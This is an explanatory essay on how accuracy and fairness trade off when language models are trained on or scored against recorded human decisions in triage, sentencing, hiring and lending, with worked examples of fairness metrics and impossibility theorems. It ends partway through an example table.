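# Predictive accuracy and fairness in language models that learn from recorded human decisions

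## Recorded decisions, accuracy and the measures of fairness

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how automated predictions and decisions affect different groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and White patients. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions about almost any written case. Researchers have used them to set prison terms, rate job applicants and decide how soon an emergency patient should see a doctor. To assess the answers, researchers usually compare them with what a judge, an employer or a nurse decided in the same case.

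Judges, employers and nurses make mistakes, and they may make more about some groups than about others. A model that closely matches their decisions will also match their mistakes, so accuracy and fairness can conflict. They can also conflict when the recorded decisions are sound, and sometimes the conflict comes only from how accuracy or fairness is measured.

### One triage level, four different things

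Most US emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1 (immediate danger) to level 5 (least urgent). A triage nurse assigns the level using vital signs and judgment. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. Nurses had assigned level 3 to some patients in septic shock, a life-threatening drop in blood pressure that follows an infection. These patients later needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise their blood pressure.

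For such a patient, the recorded decision is the nurse's level 3. The correct decision is the level the nurse should have assigned, which was 1 or 2. The later outcome is the breathing tube. The prediction is the level a language model gives based on the patient's details. If the model predicts level 2, its answer is scored as an error against the record, while a model that repeats the nurse's level 3 is scored as correct.

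Sax and colleagues estimated that the urgency level nurses recorded was wrong in 32.2% of visits. In most of these visits the level was too urgent, but in 3.3% of all visits it was not urgent enough, which is the more dangerous error. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of this error than White patients.

Sax and colleagues inferred the correct triage level from the treatment each patient received, which amounts to using the outcome as a stand-in for correctness. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, decided against using later outcomes as a main endpoint, since a patient whom the nurse rightly treats as urgent may avoid intensive care because treatment came in time. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*,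 argue that triage has no gold standard and that outcomes leave out what the nurse could know at the time. Outcomes are probably good enough to expose a missed case of septic shock, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a patient with stomach pain belonged at level 2 or level 3.

In courts and banks, the outcome may not exist. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. It also cites credit research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for all applicants.

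The record covers every case, so most of the accuracy that researchers report for language models on these tasks is agreement with the record. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a triage study, uses the nurse's level as its "ground-truth label". Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs on Trial* that more accurate models show more bias, and they measure accuracy by closeness to the sentences that Chinese courts imposed. Young and Matthews (2026), who audited five models in *EQUITRIAGE*, acknowledge that their accuracy figures measure "agreement with an imperfect standard". The model may also have had less information than the human. In the test by Heerschap and colleagues, the nurses had seen the patients and taken their vital signs. The software had neither advantage, so a mismatch was not necessarily the software's mistake.

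In machine learning, a label is the value that a model learns to predict or is scored against. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats the gap between the available label and what people actually care about as a measurement problem. When that gap differs systematically by group, the result is label bias, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

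### How a language model meets recorded decisions

Some recorded decisions reach a model during general pre-training, when it learns to continue text of every kind. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open eight-terabyte collection of training text, contains 6.7 million US court cases alongside patents and regulations. Nobody marks the rulings as answers to learn, but the model can still learn patterns that link the features of a case to its result, including irrelevant ones. Hu and colleagues give the example that higher courts handle more serious crimes, so a model might predict a harsher sentence merely because a higher court heard the case.

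Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of one task, is more direct. Guerra-Adames and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a general model with 12 billion parameters, on emergency files from Bordeaux University Hospital, with the nurse's triage level as the label. This training adjusts the model until its answers resemble the nurses', whatever the nurses' reasons were. The team wanted this because they meant to study the nurses' decisions through the model. The same property is a hazard for someone who wants a good triage tool, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows in a model of police searches that an algorithm predicting human decisions inherits the bias in them.

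In a zero-shot test, the model receives instructions and a case, with no worked examples, and researchers use the record only to score its answer. Heerschap and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 this way on 10,030 hospital visits, and the level it assigned matched the nurse's in 57.5% of them. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that a language model can recommend whom to hire without learning from human ratings. If a zero-shot model treats two groups differently, the cause lies in its earlier training. The test records can't have contributed unless copies of them were in the pre-training text.

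### Measures of accuracy

In an invented example, five patients have recorded levels of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2, and a model predicts 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3.

The share correct is the fraction of cases in which the prediction equals the record. Here that is three out of five, or 60%. The measure counts all wrong predictions equally, however far they are from the record, so some researchers also report a looser measure. Heerschap and colleagues also counted answers one level too urgent as correct, which raised GPT-5.2's figure from 57.5% to 86.1%.

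Predicted prison terms rarely match the recorded ones exactly, so the usual measure is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between prediction and record, regardless of direction. If courts imposed 12, 24 and 60 months and a model predicts 18, 24 and 48, the distances are 6, 0 and 12 months, and the mean is 6. Because the measure ignores direction, it can be equal for two groups that the model treats differently. In a hypothetical case from Hu and colleagues, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, and a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women. The error is 50 months for each sex, even though the predicted sentence for women is twice as long.

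Weighted kappa (κ) suits ordered scales such as triage levels. It compares the disagreement between model and record with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the common quadratic version, each disagreement counts as the square of the distance in levels. The squared distances for the five patients are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, a mean of 0.4. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the five recorded levels with each of the five predicted levels. The squared distances for these 25 pairs add up to 28, a mean of 1.12. So κ = 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.12, or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A model that puts every patient at level 3 would match two of the five records, or 40%, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

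The fine-tuned Bordeaux model reached a weighted kappa of 0.718. Guerra-Adames and colleagues compared this with published figures of 0.61 to 0.81 for agreement between human experts, so the model matched the record about as closely as experts match one another. This is impressive imitation, but experts who agree with one another can share a bias.

### Measures of fairness

The measures below compare two groups, *a* and *b*. A person's group is A, their label is Y (1 if favourable, 0 if not) and the model's decision is Ŷ. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group *a* that the model selects.

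- Demographic parity: the model selects the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- Equal true positive rates, or equality of opportunity: among people with a favourable label, the model selects the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- Equalized odds: the true positive rates are equal, and so are the false positive rates, the shares selected among people with an unfavourable label. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
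- Calibration: among people with the same score S from the model, the same share of each group has the label or outcome. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s.
- Counterfactual effect: the change in the model's output *f* when only the personal attribute in a case changes and everything else, *x*, stays as it was. f(x, a) − f(x, b), which should be zero.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds and a weaker measure, equal opportunity. The counterfactual effect builds on an older method, the correspondence experiment, in which social scientists send employers matching applications under different names. Researchers can easily run this experiment on a language model with thousands of cases. They usually report the flip rate, which is the share of pairs in which changing the name changes the model's answer, and the direction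 of the flips, because flips cancel out on average if they favour each group equally often.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others on the same people. The table shows an employer's recorded decisions and a model's decisions on 200 invented job applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Employer invited (the record) | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, model invited | 48 | 24 |
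| Employer rejected (the record) | 40 | 70 |
| Of these, model invited | 8 | 14 |
| All invitations by the model | 56 | 38 |
| Agreement with the record | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Model's invitations that match the record | 86% | 63% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups and satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity by 18 percentage points. Group B's selection rate is 68% of group A's, and Gaebler and colleagues note that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission regards a ratio below 80% as particularly concerning. The model also fails calibration, if one treats "invite" as a score. Of the people the model invites, the employer invited 86% in group A and 63% in group B. The base rate, the share of people with a favourable label, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

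If a perfect copy of the employer replaced this model, agreement would rise from 80% to 100%, equalized odds would still hold, and calibration would now hold too, but the gap in selection rates would grow from 18 points to 30. The table doesn't show whether that is worse, because it has no row for the correct decision. The copy is right about everyone if the employer was, but if the employer wrongly turned away 30 good applicants from group B, the copy turns away the same 30 and still passes every test that uses the record as Y.

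Equal true positive rates, equalized odds and calibration are only as trustworthy as the Y used to compute them, while demographic parity and the counterfactual effect don't require a Y. An auditor can also use a later outcome as Y instead of the recorded decision, as Young and Matthews did when they tested calibration against hospital admission. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of their models, did very well on this test. Among patients it placed at the same urgency level, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet when Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex and first name, the level changed in 12.0% of pairs, and the female version was rated less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. Those figures imply a net disadvantage to the female version in roughly 4 pairs out of 100, which is easy to miss when comparing admission rates.

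### Proxies

Conversely, a model with no counterfactual effect can produce a large group disparity. Suppose the model in the table ignores names and group membership and invites only the applicants whose employment history has no gaps, who are 56 people in group A and 38 in group B. Swapping the names on all 200 applications would not change any decision, so the 18-point gap would remain.

Employment history is a proxy here, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. A proxy can carry only a little of this information. Guessing an applicant's group from employment history alone would be right for 118 of the 200 applicants, or 59%. A proxy may also be sensible to consider, if steady employment does predict good work, so a disparity that results from using one is not automatically unfair.

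Simply deleting the protected attribute is ineffective because other inputs also encode it, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about name-swapping tests. A system that removed names before rating anyone would pass, but this would offer limited assurance. When they removed names and pronouns from real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, the ratios between the groups' selection rates barely changed.

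The problem is harder with free text than with a form. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) imagine a sentence explaining that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she had grown up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" leaves the sentence incomplete, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy. Race is similarly hard to remove from clinical notes. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), the researchers deleted telephone area codes and words such as "Harlem" from one hospital's notes because these were strong proxies for race. Simple word-counting classifiers could still predict patients' race from redacted notes, scoring about 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

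A model that can infer a person's group does not necessarily act on it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés with no names and identical language skills, which differed only in a short closing passage on community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background in about 76% of cases. They always succeeded with the plainest hints, but with the faintest their success rates ranged from 9% to 69%. When Chen and Xiao asked for suitability scores, any common difference between minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts was less than 0.13 points out of 100. The shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models shortlisted every candidate, which left almost no room for a disparity to appear.

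## Theory when the labels are correct

If every recorded decision was right, a model that matches the record is also correct. Requiring fairness can still reduce accuracy, because one group may have a higher base rate than another. How much accuracy falls depends on the fairness measure, the information in the case files and how good the model was to begin with.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

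Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained optimisation. Among all models whose disparity stays within a limit ε, the designer looks for the one with the fewest errors:

minimise P(Ŷ ≠ Y) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| ≤ ε

This version limits the gap in selection rates, but a designer could limit a gap in error rates instead. The best models for each value of ε form the fairness-accuracy frontier, where neither accuracy nor the chosen fairness measure can improve without making the other worse.

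In the invented example of 200 job applicants, the employer invited 60 of the 100 people in group A and 30 of the 100 in group B. If the employer was right about everyone, a model that makes the same decisions has no errors and leaves a gap of 30 points between the groups' invitation rates. To narrow the gap by one point, the model must make one error, either rejecting a good applicant from group A or inviting an unsuitable one from group B. A limit of 20 points therefore requires 10 errors, and a limit of zero requires 30, or 15% of all applicants. On a graph of errors against the gap, this frontier is a straight line.

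Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no model can beat the last of these figures. A group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate, p. Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate, s, so:

error in a + error in b ≥ |s − p_a| + |s − p_b| ≥ |p_a − p_b|

With base rates of 60% and 30%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. If group B were only 5% of the applicants, a model could select 60% of each group and make all its errors in group B. Its error rate would then be 30% in that group but only 1.5% overall.

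The bound matters less for weaker models. The imperfect model in the earlier table was wrong on 20% of the cases in each group. Those error rates add up to 40 points, which already exceeds the minimum, so the theorem doesn't show that parity would reduce that model's accuracy.

A frontier can also be curved, so that the first steps towards fairness require little sacrifice. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) simulated a city that spends $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more.

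| Share of rides offered to Black residents | White residents who avoid jail | Black residents who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 610 | 70 | 680 |
| 30% | 510 | 220 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 190 | 430 | 620 |
| 90% | 50 | 470 | 520 |

Moving from 30% to 50% sends 20 more people to jail, and the next step sends another 90. The 10% option is off the frontier, because the 30% option keeps more people out of jail and is closer to an even split. Whether the 70% option is on the frontier depends on how fairness is measured. If fairness means an even split, it is off the frontier, because it is no fairer than the 30% option and keeps far fewer people out of jail. If fairness means keeping as many Black residents as possible out of jail, it is on the frontier. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans to choose among the five options. The even split was the most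 popular, and only 19% chose the option that keeps the most people out of jail.

The inputs to a model also shape its frontier. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, measure fairness by the gap between two groups' error rates. They call inputs group-balanced if the algorithm that is best for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. Fairness can justify a change that increases errors for both groups only when the inputs are not group-balanced. For example, if a hospital records data more accurately for rich patients than for poor ones, even the best algorithm for poor patients may make more errors on them than on the rich. Reducing the gap further would then make diagnosis worse for both groups. Liang and colleagues keep algorithms that do this on the frontier because their definition covers designers who care only about equality.

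### Why the measures conflict

Fairness measures also conflict with one another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were accurate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how both could be true.

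Here the label means reoffending, so a false positive is a person whom the score wrongly rates as high risk. Take a group of N people with base rate p, true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR. It contains N × p × TPR true positives and N × (1 − p) × FPR false positives. Precision, or PPV, is the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right, so the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Substituting the two counts and solving for the false positive rate gives:

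FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Suppose precision is 60% and the true positive rate is 70% for both groups. The false positive rate is then 49% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to 30% without changing the precision would reduce their true positive rate to 43%, so the score would miss more than half of the Black defendants who reoffend.

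Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the label.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the label get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't have the label get the same average score in both groups.

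All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the label and m₀ the average for everyone else, which balance makes the same in both groups. Then p_a = p_a m₁ + (1 − p_a) m₀, and the same equation holds for group b. Subtracting one from the other gives:

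p_a − p_b = (p_a − p_b)(m₁ − m₀)

So either the base rates are equal or m₁ − m₀ is 1, which means everyone with the label scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold when base rates are equal by giving everyone the same score. That score can't tell people apart, so their proof doesn't show that a useful score can meet all three conditions.

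Smola and Smola go further and prove that no finite list of fairness tests can certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can pass every test on the list and fail another. But their proof treats any statistical difference between groups as possible unfairness, which is much broader than what most people mean by the word.

These theorems concern exact equality. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the violations must be. For a yes-or-no label and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they prove that:

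miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

The left side adds up the gaps between groups, weighting each by the number of people it affects. The last term is group A's share of the people with the label minus its share of the people without it. In the job example, group A makes up 67% of the good applicants and 36% of the others, a difference of 0.303. The imperfect model's two answers can be turned into scores by using the actual share of good applicants among the people who get each answer, which is 0.77 for "invite" and 0.17 for "reject". The mean squared error is then 0.159, and multiplying it by 0.303 gives 0.048. Because the model satisfies equalized odds, all of this unfairness is miscalibration.

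By this measure, a more accurate model has less total unfairness, so accuracy and fairness improve together. When Elzayn and Goldin gave models of the COMPAS data more information about each defendant, total unfairness fell. Methods designed to reduce one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and the total often rose because accuracy fell. But the identity adds up signed gaps, so a gap that favours one group can cancel a gap that favours the other, and a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

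### One threshold for everyone

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider how a court should use risk scores to decide which defendants to detain to prevent violent crime. Let r be a defendant's true risk of committing such a crime and c the harm of detaining one person, measured in crimes. Detaining the defendant has an expected net benefit of r − c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever group they belong to, because any other rule detains someone below that threshold or releases someone above it.

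Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates across groups generally requires a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared both approaches with a single threshold, using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and rules that each detained 30% of them. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under equal detention rates, and 7% more under equal false positive rates, than under the single threshold. But the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants.

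This tension would remain even if base rates were equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a 20% risk, while in another group half have a 5% risk and half a 35% risk. Both groups average 20%, but a court that detains people above a 30% threshold would detain nobody in the first group and half of the second. Detention and error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ even if the court holds everyone to the same standard. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality.

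A dishonest designer could discriminate even with calibrated scores and a single threshold. In a hypothetical case from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, Black and White defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20%. The designer uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the same information about White defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the same 30% threshold applies to everyone, but only Black defendants go to jail. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* compares this tactic to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their individual income and credit history. The case for a single threshold therefore requires scores that are calibrated and also use the available information equally well for every group.

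The argument also covers only immediate costs and benefits. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* accepts that a bank could have good reason to apply different lending standards to different groups if doing so distributes wealth better over time.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the threshold result to many other fairness measures. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies one threshold per group, if the rule may treat the groups separately. Sometimes the rule selects the people below the threshold instead of those above it. In one simulation, a positive decision benefits people who have the label and harms those who don't, like a treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy. Along most of the frontier, the rule for one group selected the people least likely to benefit. Few patients would call this fair, although it equalised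 the groups' average benefit with the smallest loss to the decision-maker.

### When constraints harm the people they should protect

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that popular fairness constraints often do this kind of damage in practice. They trained models on a US health survey to estimate the risk of diabetes, assuming that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A model that was not given race or ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. It would have left nearly 14% of Asian patients without a screening they could expect to benefit from, and sent about 9% of White patients to one that would do them more harm than good.

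When the risk model includes race and ethnicity, the 1.5% threshold selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To equalise these rates at about 85%, a clinic would have to lower the threshold to about 1% for White patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and some White patients would be tested needlessly. Equalising the share of diabetics who go unscreened has a similar effect, raising that share from below 0.1% to 0.7% for Asian patients.

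This argument is strong when everyone who would benefit can have the test, as is the case here. It is weaker when resources are scarce, as with the rides to court, because helping one person then means not helping another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that including race in medical models may encourage beliefs in inherent racial differences, which is a reason to leave it out despite the drawbacks.

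The diabetes example compares each constraint with the best available rule, but a model in use may fall well short of that rule. If it is off the frontier, it can become both fairer and more accurate. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that other researchers had designed to balance accuracy against the gap in selection rates when predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Simple thresholds on an ordinary statistical model did better on both measures. The thresholds could use the protected attribute and the algorithm could not, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the thresholds also did better at the point of maximum accuracy, where the best rule is the same for both groups.

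New information can also move the frontier. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) explains that researchers tend to presume a trade-off because, if nobody can reduce errors for the worse-off group, equality requires making more errors for the other group. It cites work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in existing data. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) offers a statistical test of whether an existing algorithm can be improved in both respects.

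The two sides disagree less than it seems. Adding race and ethnicity to the diabetes model led to better decisions for both Asian and White patients, so the model without them could be improved. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues object to constraints that make an accurate model worse, which is compatible with improving an inaccurate one.

### Which results apply to language models

The incompatibility theorems and the parity bound apply unchanged when a language model gives scores or yes-or-no decisions on a fixed set of cases. The proofs don't depend on how the model works, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that theirs covers human decision-makers too.

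The threshold result is harder to use because it assumes a known risk for each person and a cut-off that anyone can inspect. A language model that only answers "invite" gives neither. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe the same difficulty with human decisions, where researchers have to infer the threshold from the results. Removing the protected attribute doesn't guarantee a common threshold. The income algorithm that Wilms and Heitz examined had no access to the attribute, yet in effect applied different thresholds to the two groups. A language model that reads free text has many more proxies for the attribute.

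Many legal and medical answers are also not yes-or-no. For prison terms in months, for example, the link between accuracy and fairness is weaker, and Elzayn and Goldin show that a more accurate model can have more total unfairness even with correct labels. The conflict between fairness measures can also disappear. Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every case in the lower half gets a score of 0.25 and every case in the upper half gets 0.75. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group and severity are unrelated. The score is calibrated for both groups, and equally severe cases get equal scores, even though the score is imprecise and the groups differ in average severity.

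Training a language model to reach a chosen point on the frontier is also difficult. A common approach is to minimize a weighted sum of error and disparity, but *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) points out that this can miss parts of the frontier and may produce models that serve only one of the two goals.

These results are hardest to apply to open-ended use, because they all assume one population, one label and one set of groups. A request to draft an email has no correct label, so error rates are undefined. Even for a single task, the population may change. Precision depends on the base rate, which is why the job model's invitations were less reliable in group B than in group A. An employer therefore can't rely on a calibration test from another employer with different applicants. Anthis and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose model cannot be fair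 across all its uses, because different populations and tasks have different requirements. They add that a system built from several fair models may still be unfair, and they recommend testing each model in the setting where people will use it.

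## Theory when the labels record unfair decisions

When some recorded decisions are wrong, a model can match the record more closely while making fewer correct decisions. A model trained on unfair decisions does not always repeat them. That depends largely on whether anything in the case files predicts who was treated unfairly.

### One bank, three kinds of unfairness

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B ask a bank for a loan. In each group 250 people deserve one, and the files show clearly who they are. The bank decides every case in group A correctly. In group B it rejects everyone who doesn't deserve a loan, but also some people who do. An engineer trains a model on the bank's decisions, with each applicant's group as one of the inputs. A merit rule would approve exactly the 500 deserving people.

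Suppose the bank rejects 20% of group B's deserving applicants at random, which is 50 people. The record contains 200 approvals and 50 rejections for deserving people in group B. Nothing in the files distinguishes these 50 from the other 200, so the model has to treat all 250 alike, and it matches the bank's decisions more often if it approves them. The model that best matches the record therefore follows the merit rule. Although it learned only from the bank's decisions, it approves 50% of both groups, while the bank approved 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

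If the bank rejects 60% at random, the record contains 100 approvals and 150 rejections for the same 250 people. The model now rejects all 250, because that matches 90% of the bank's decisions, while the merit rule would match only 85%. This model is worse than the bank, which approved 100 deserving people from group B.

Finally, suppose the bank again wrongly rejects only 50 people, but they all live in one district where every resident belongs to group B and the bank never lends. The model can match every decision by rejecting everyone from that district.

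| Deserving people in group B whom the bank rejects | Best-matching model | Agreement with the record | Correct decisions | Group B approved by the bank | Group B approved by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, at random | Approves all the deserving | 95% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| 150, at random | Rejects all of group B | 90% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| 50, all in one district | Rejects the whole district | 100% | 95% | 40% | 40% |

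The top and bottom rows have the same number of unfair rejections and the same disparity in the bank's decisions. The model removes the disparity in one case and copies it in the other, and the only difference is whether the district predicts the bank's mistakes. A simpler model that ignored the district would have approved all the deserving applicants. When a model learns to use the district, its agreement with the record rises from 95% to 100% and its correctness falls from 100% to 95%. A language model reads the whole file, so it has more chances to find such a feature than a scorecard with ten inputs. The same arithmetic applies if researchers don't train a model but choose the one of several existing models that agrees best with the record.

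If the bank rejects deserving members of group B at random, the model learns to reject them too once the bank has rejected more than half. The threshold is lower if the files don't reliably show who is deserving. If only 75% of the people in group B who look deserving really are, and the bank rejects a share ν of that 75%, the record contains approvals for 0.75 × (1 − ν) of the people who look deserving. This is less than half when ν exceeds one third. Blum and Stangl (2019) analyse random mislabelling of this kind in *Recovering from Biased Data*.

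It also takes less label bias to exclude a whole group if the decision-maker needs better than even odds. If a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a repayment chance of at least 80%, so understating a group's chances by more than a fifth excludes everyone in it. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, took repayment rates from US credit-score data as correct and scaled down those of Black borrowers to imitate label bias. Even at fairly low levels of bias, the most profitable rule excluded all Black applicants.

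A model's agreement with the recorded decisions is a poor indicator of how unfair they are. In the bank example, the best possible agreement falls from 100% to 87.5% as the share of random wrongful rejections rises to half, then climbs back to 100% as the bank approaches rejecting everyone in group B. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found a similar fall and rise in simulated data. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, explain that under extreme bias a model can predict the labels from group membership alone.

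Hiding applicants' group from the model solves the 60% case. The training data then contain 350 approvals and 150 rejections among all deserving applicants, so the model approves them all. Favier and colleagues accept this remedy when equally qualified members of both groups are equally deserving. But the remedy fails if a proxy reveals the group, and it does nothing about the district.

### Scores

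Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. In the 20% case, an accurate model of the bank gives deserving people a score of 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and gives everyone else 0. With a cut-off of 0.5, all the deserving applicants get loans. But if the bank can afford only 300 loans and gives them to the highest scorers, it lends to all 250 deserving people in group A and only 50 in group B. The average scores of the two groups are 0.5 and 0.4, which matches the disparity in the bank's original decisions. A chatbot that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would also reproduce that disparity.

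In the 60% case, by contrast, scores help. Deserving people in group B score 0.4 and the others 0, so anyone who knew about the bias could recover the merit rule with a cut-off of 0.3 for group B. Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that random mislabelling rescales the scores within a group but keeps their order. In the district case, deserving people from the district score 0, like the undeserving, so the order is lost and no cut-off can separate them.

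For decisions such as prison terms, how much of the unfairness a model reproduces depends on how its errors are measured. Suppose identical cases in one group normally bring 24 months, but judges add 12 months to 20% of them at random. The prediction with the smallest mean absolute error is the median, 24 months, which leaves out the unfair addition. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, 26.4 months, which adds 2.4 months to every case. If judges add the 12 months to 60% of the cases, the median rises to 36 months and the mean to 31.2.

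### Is the trade-off circular?

In the 60% case, replacing the best-matching model with the merit rule lowers agreement by 5 percentage points. A researcher who had only the bank's records would probably report this as the cost of fairness. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that such reports are circular. Their argument has four premises:

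1. Researchers usually measure accuracy as the share of predictions that match the labels.
2. Past unfairness made some labels wrong, especially for the groups that fairness research is meant to help. For example, US lenders turned down creditworthy Black applicants, and the data mark these people as likely defaulters.
3. For such people, contradicting the label is the right decision, so a loss of measured accuracy can be a gain in real accuracy.
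4. Many researchers cite biased labels as a reason to pursue fairness, and then treat the same labels as true when they calculate accuracy.

Cooper and Abrams conclude that the supposed trade-off sets fairness against past unfairness, which makes it "tautological".

This conclusion holds in the bank example, where the merit rule contradicts the record 150 times in the 60% case and the bank was wrong each time. But it is too strong if only part of a disparity is unfair. Suppose that only 200 people in group B deserve a loan and the bank approves 150 of them. The approval rates are then 50% and 30%, and half of the 20-point gap reflects a real difference. A model that satisfied demographic parity by approving the 250 strongest applicants in each group would contradict the record 100 times. It would correct the bank in 50 of these cases and approve someone who doesn't deserve a loan in the other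 50, so only half of the measured loss of accuracy would be real.

Separating the two halves requires the correct labels, which are often unavailable. Favier and colleagues give an invented example with 63 men and 37 women:

| Highest degree | Men with a favourable label | Women with a favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |
| All | 71% | 27% |

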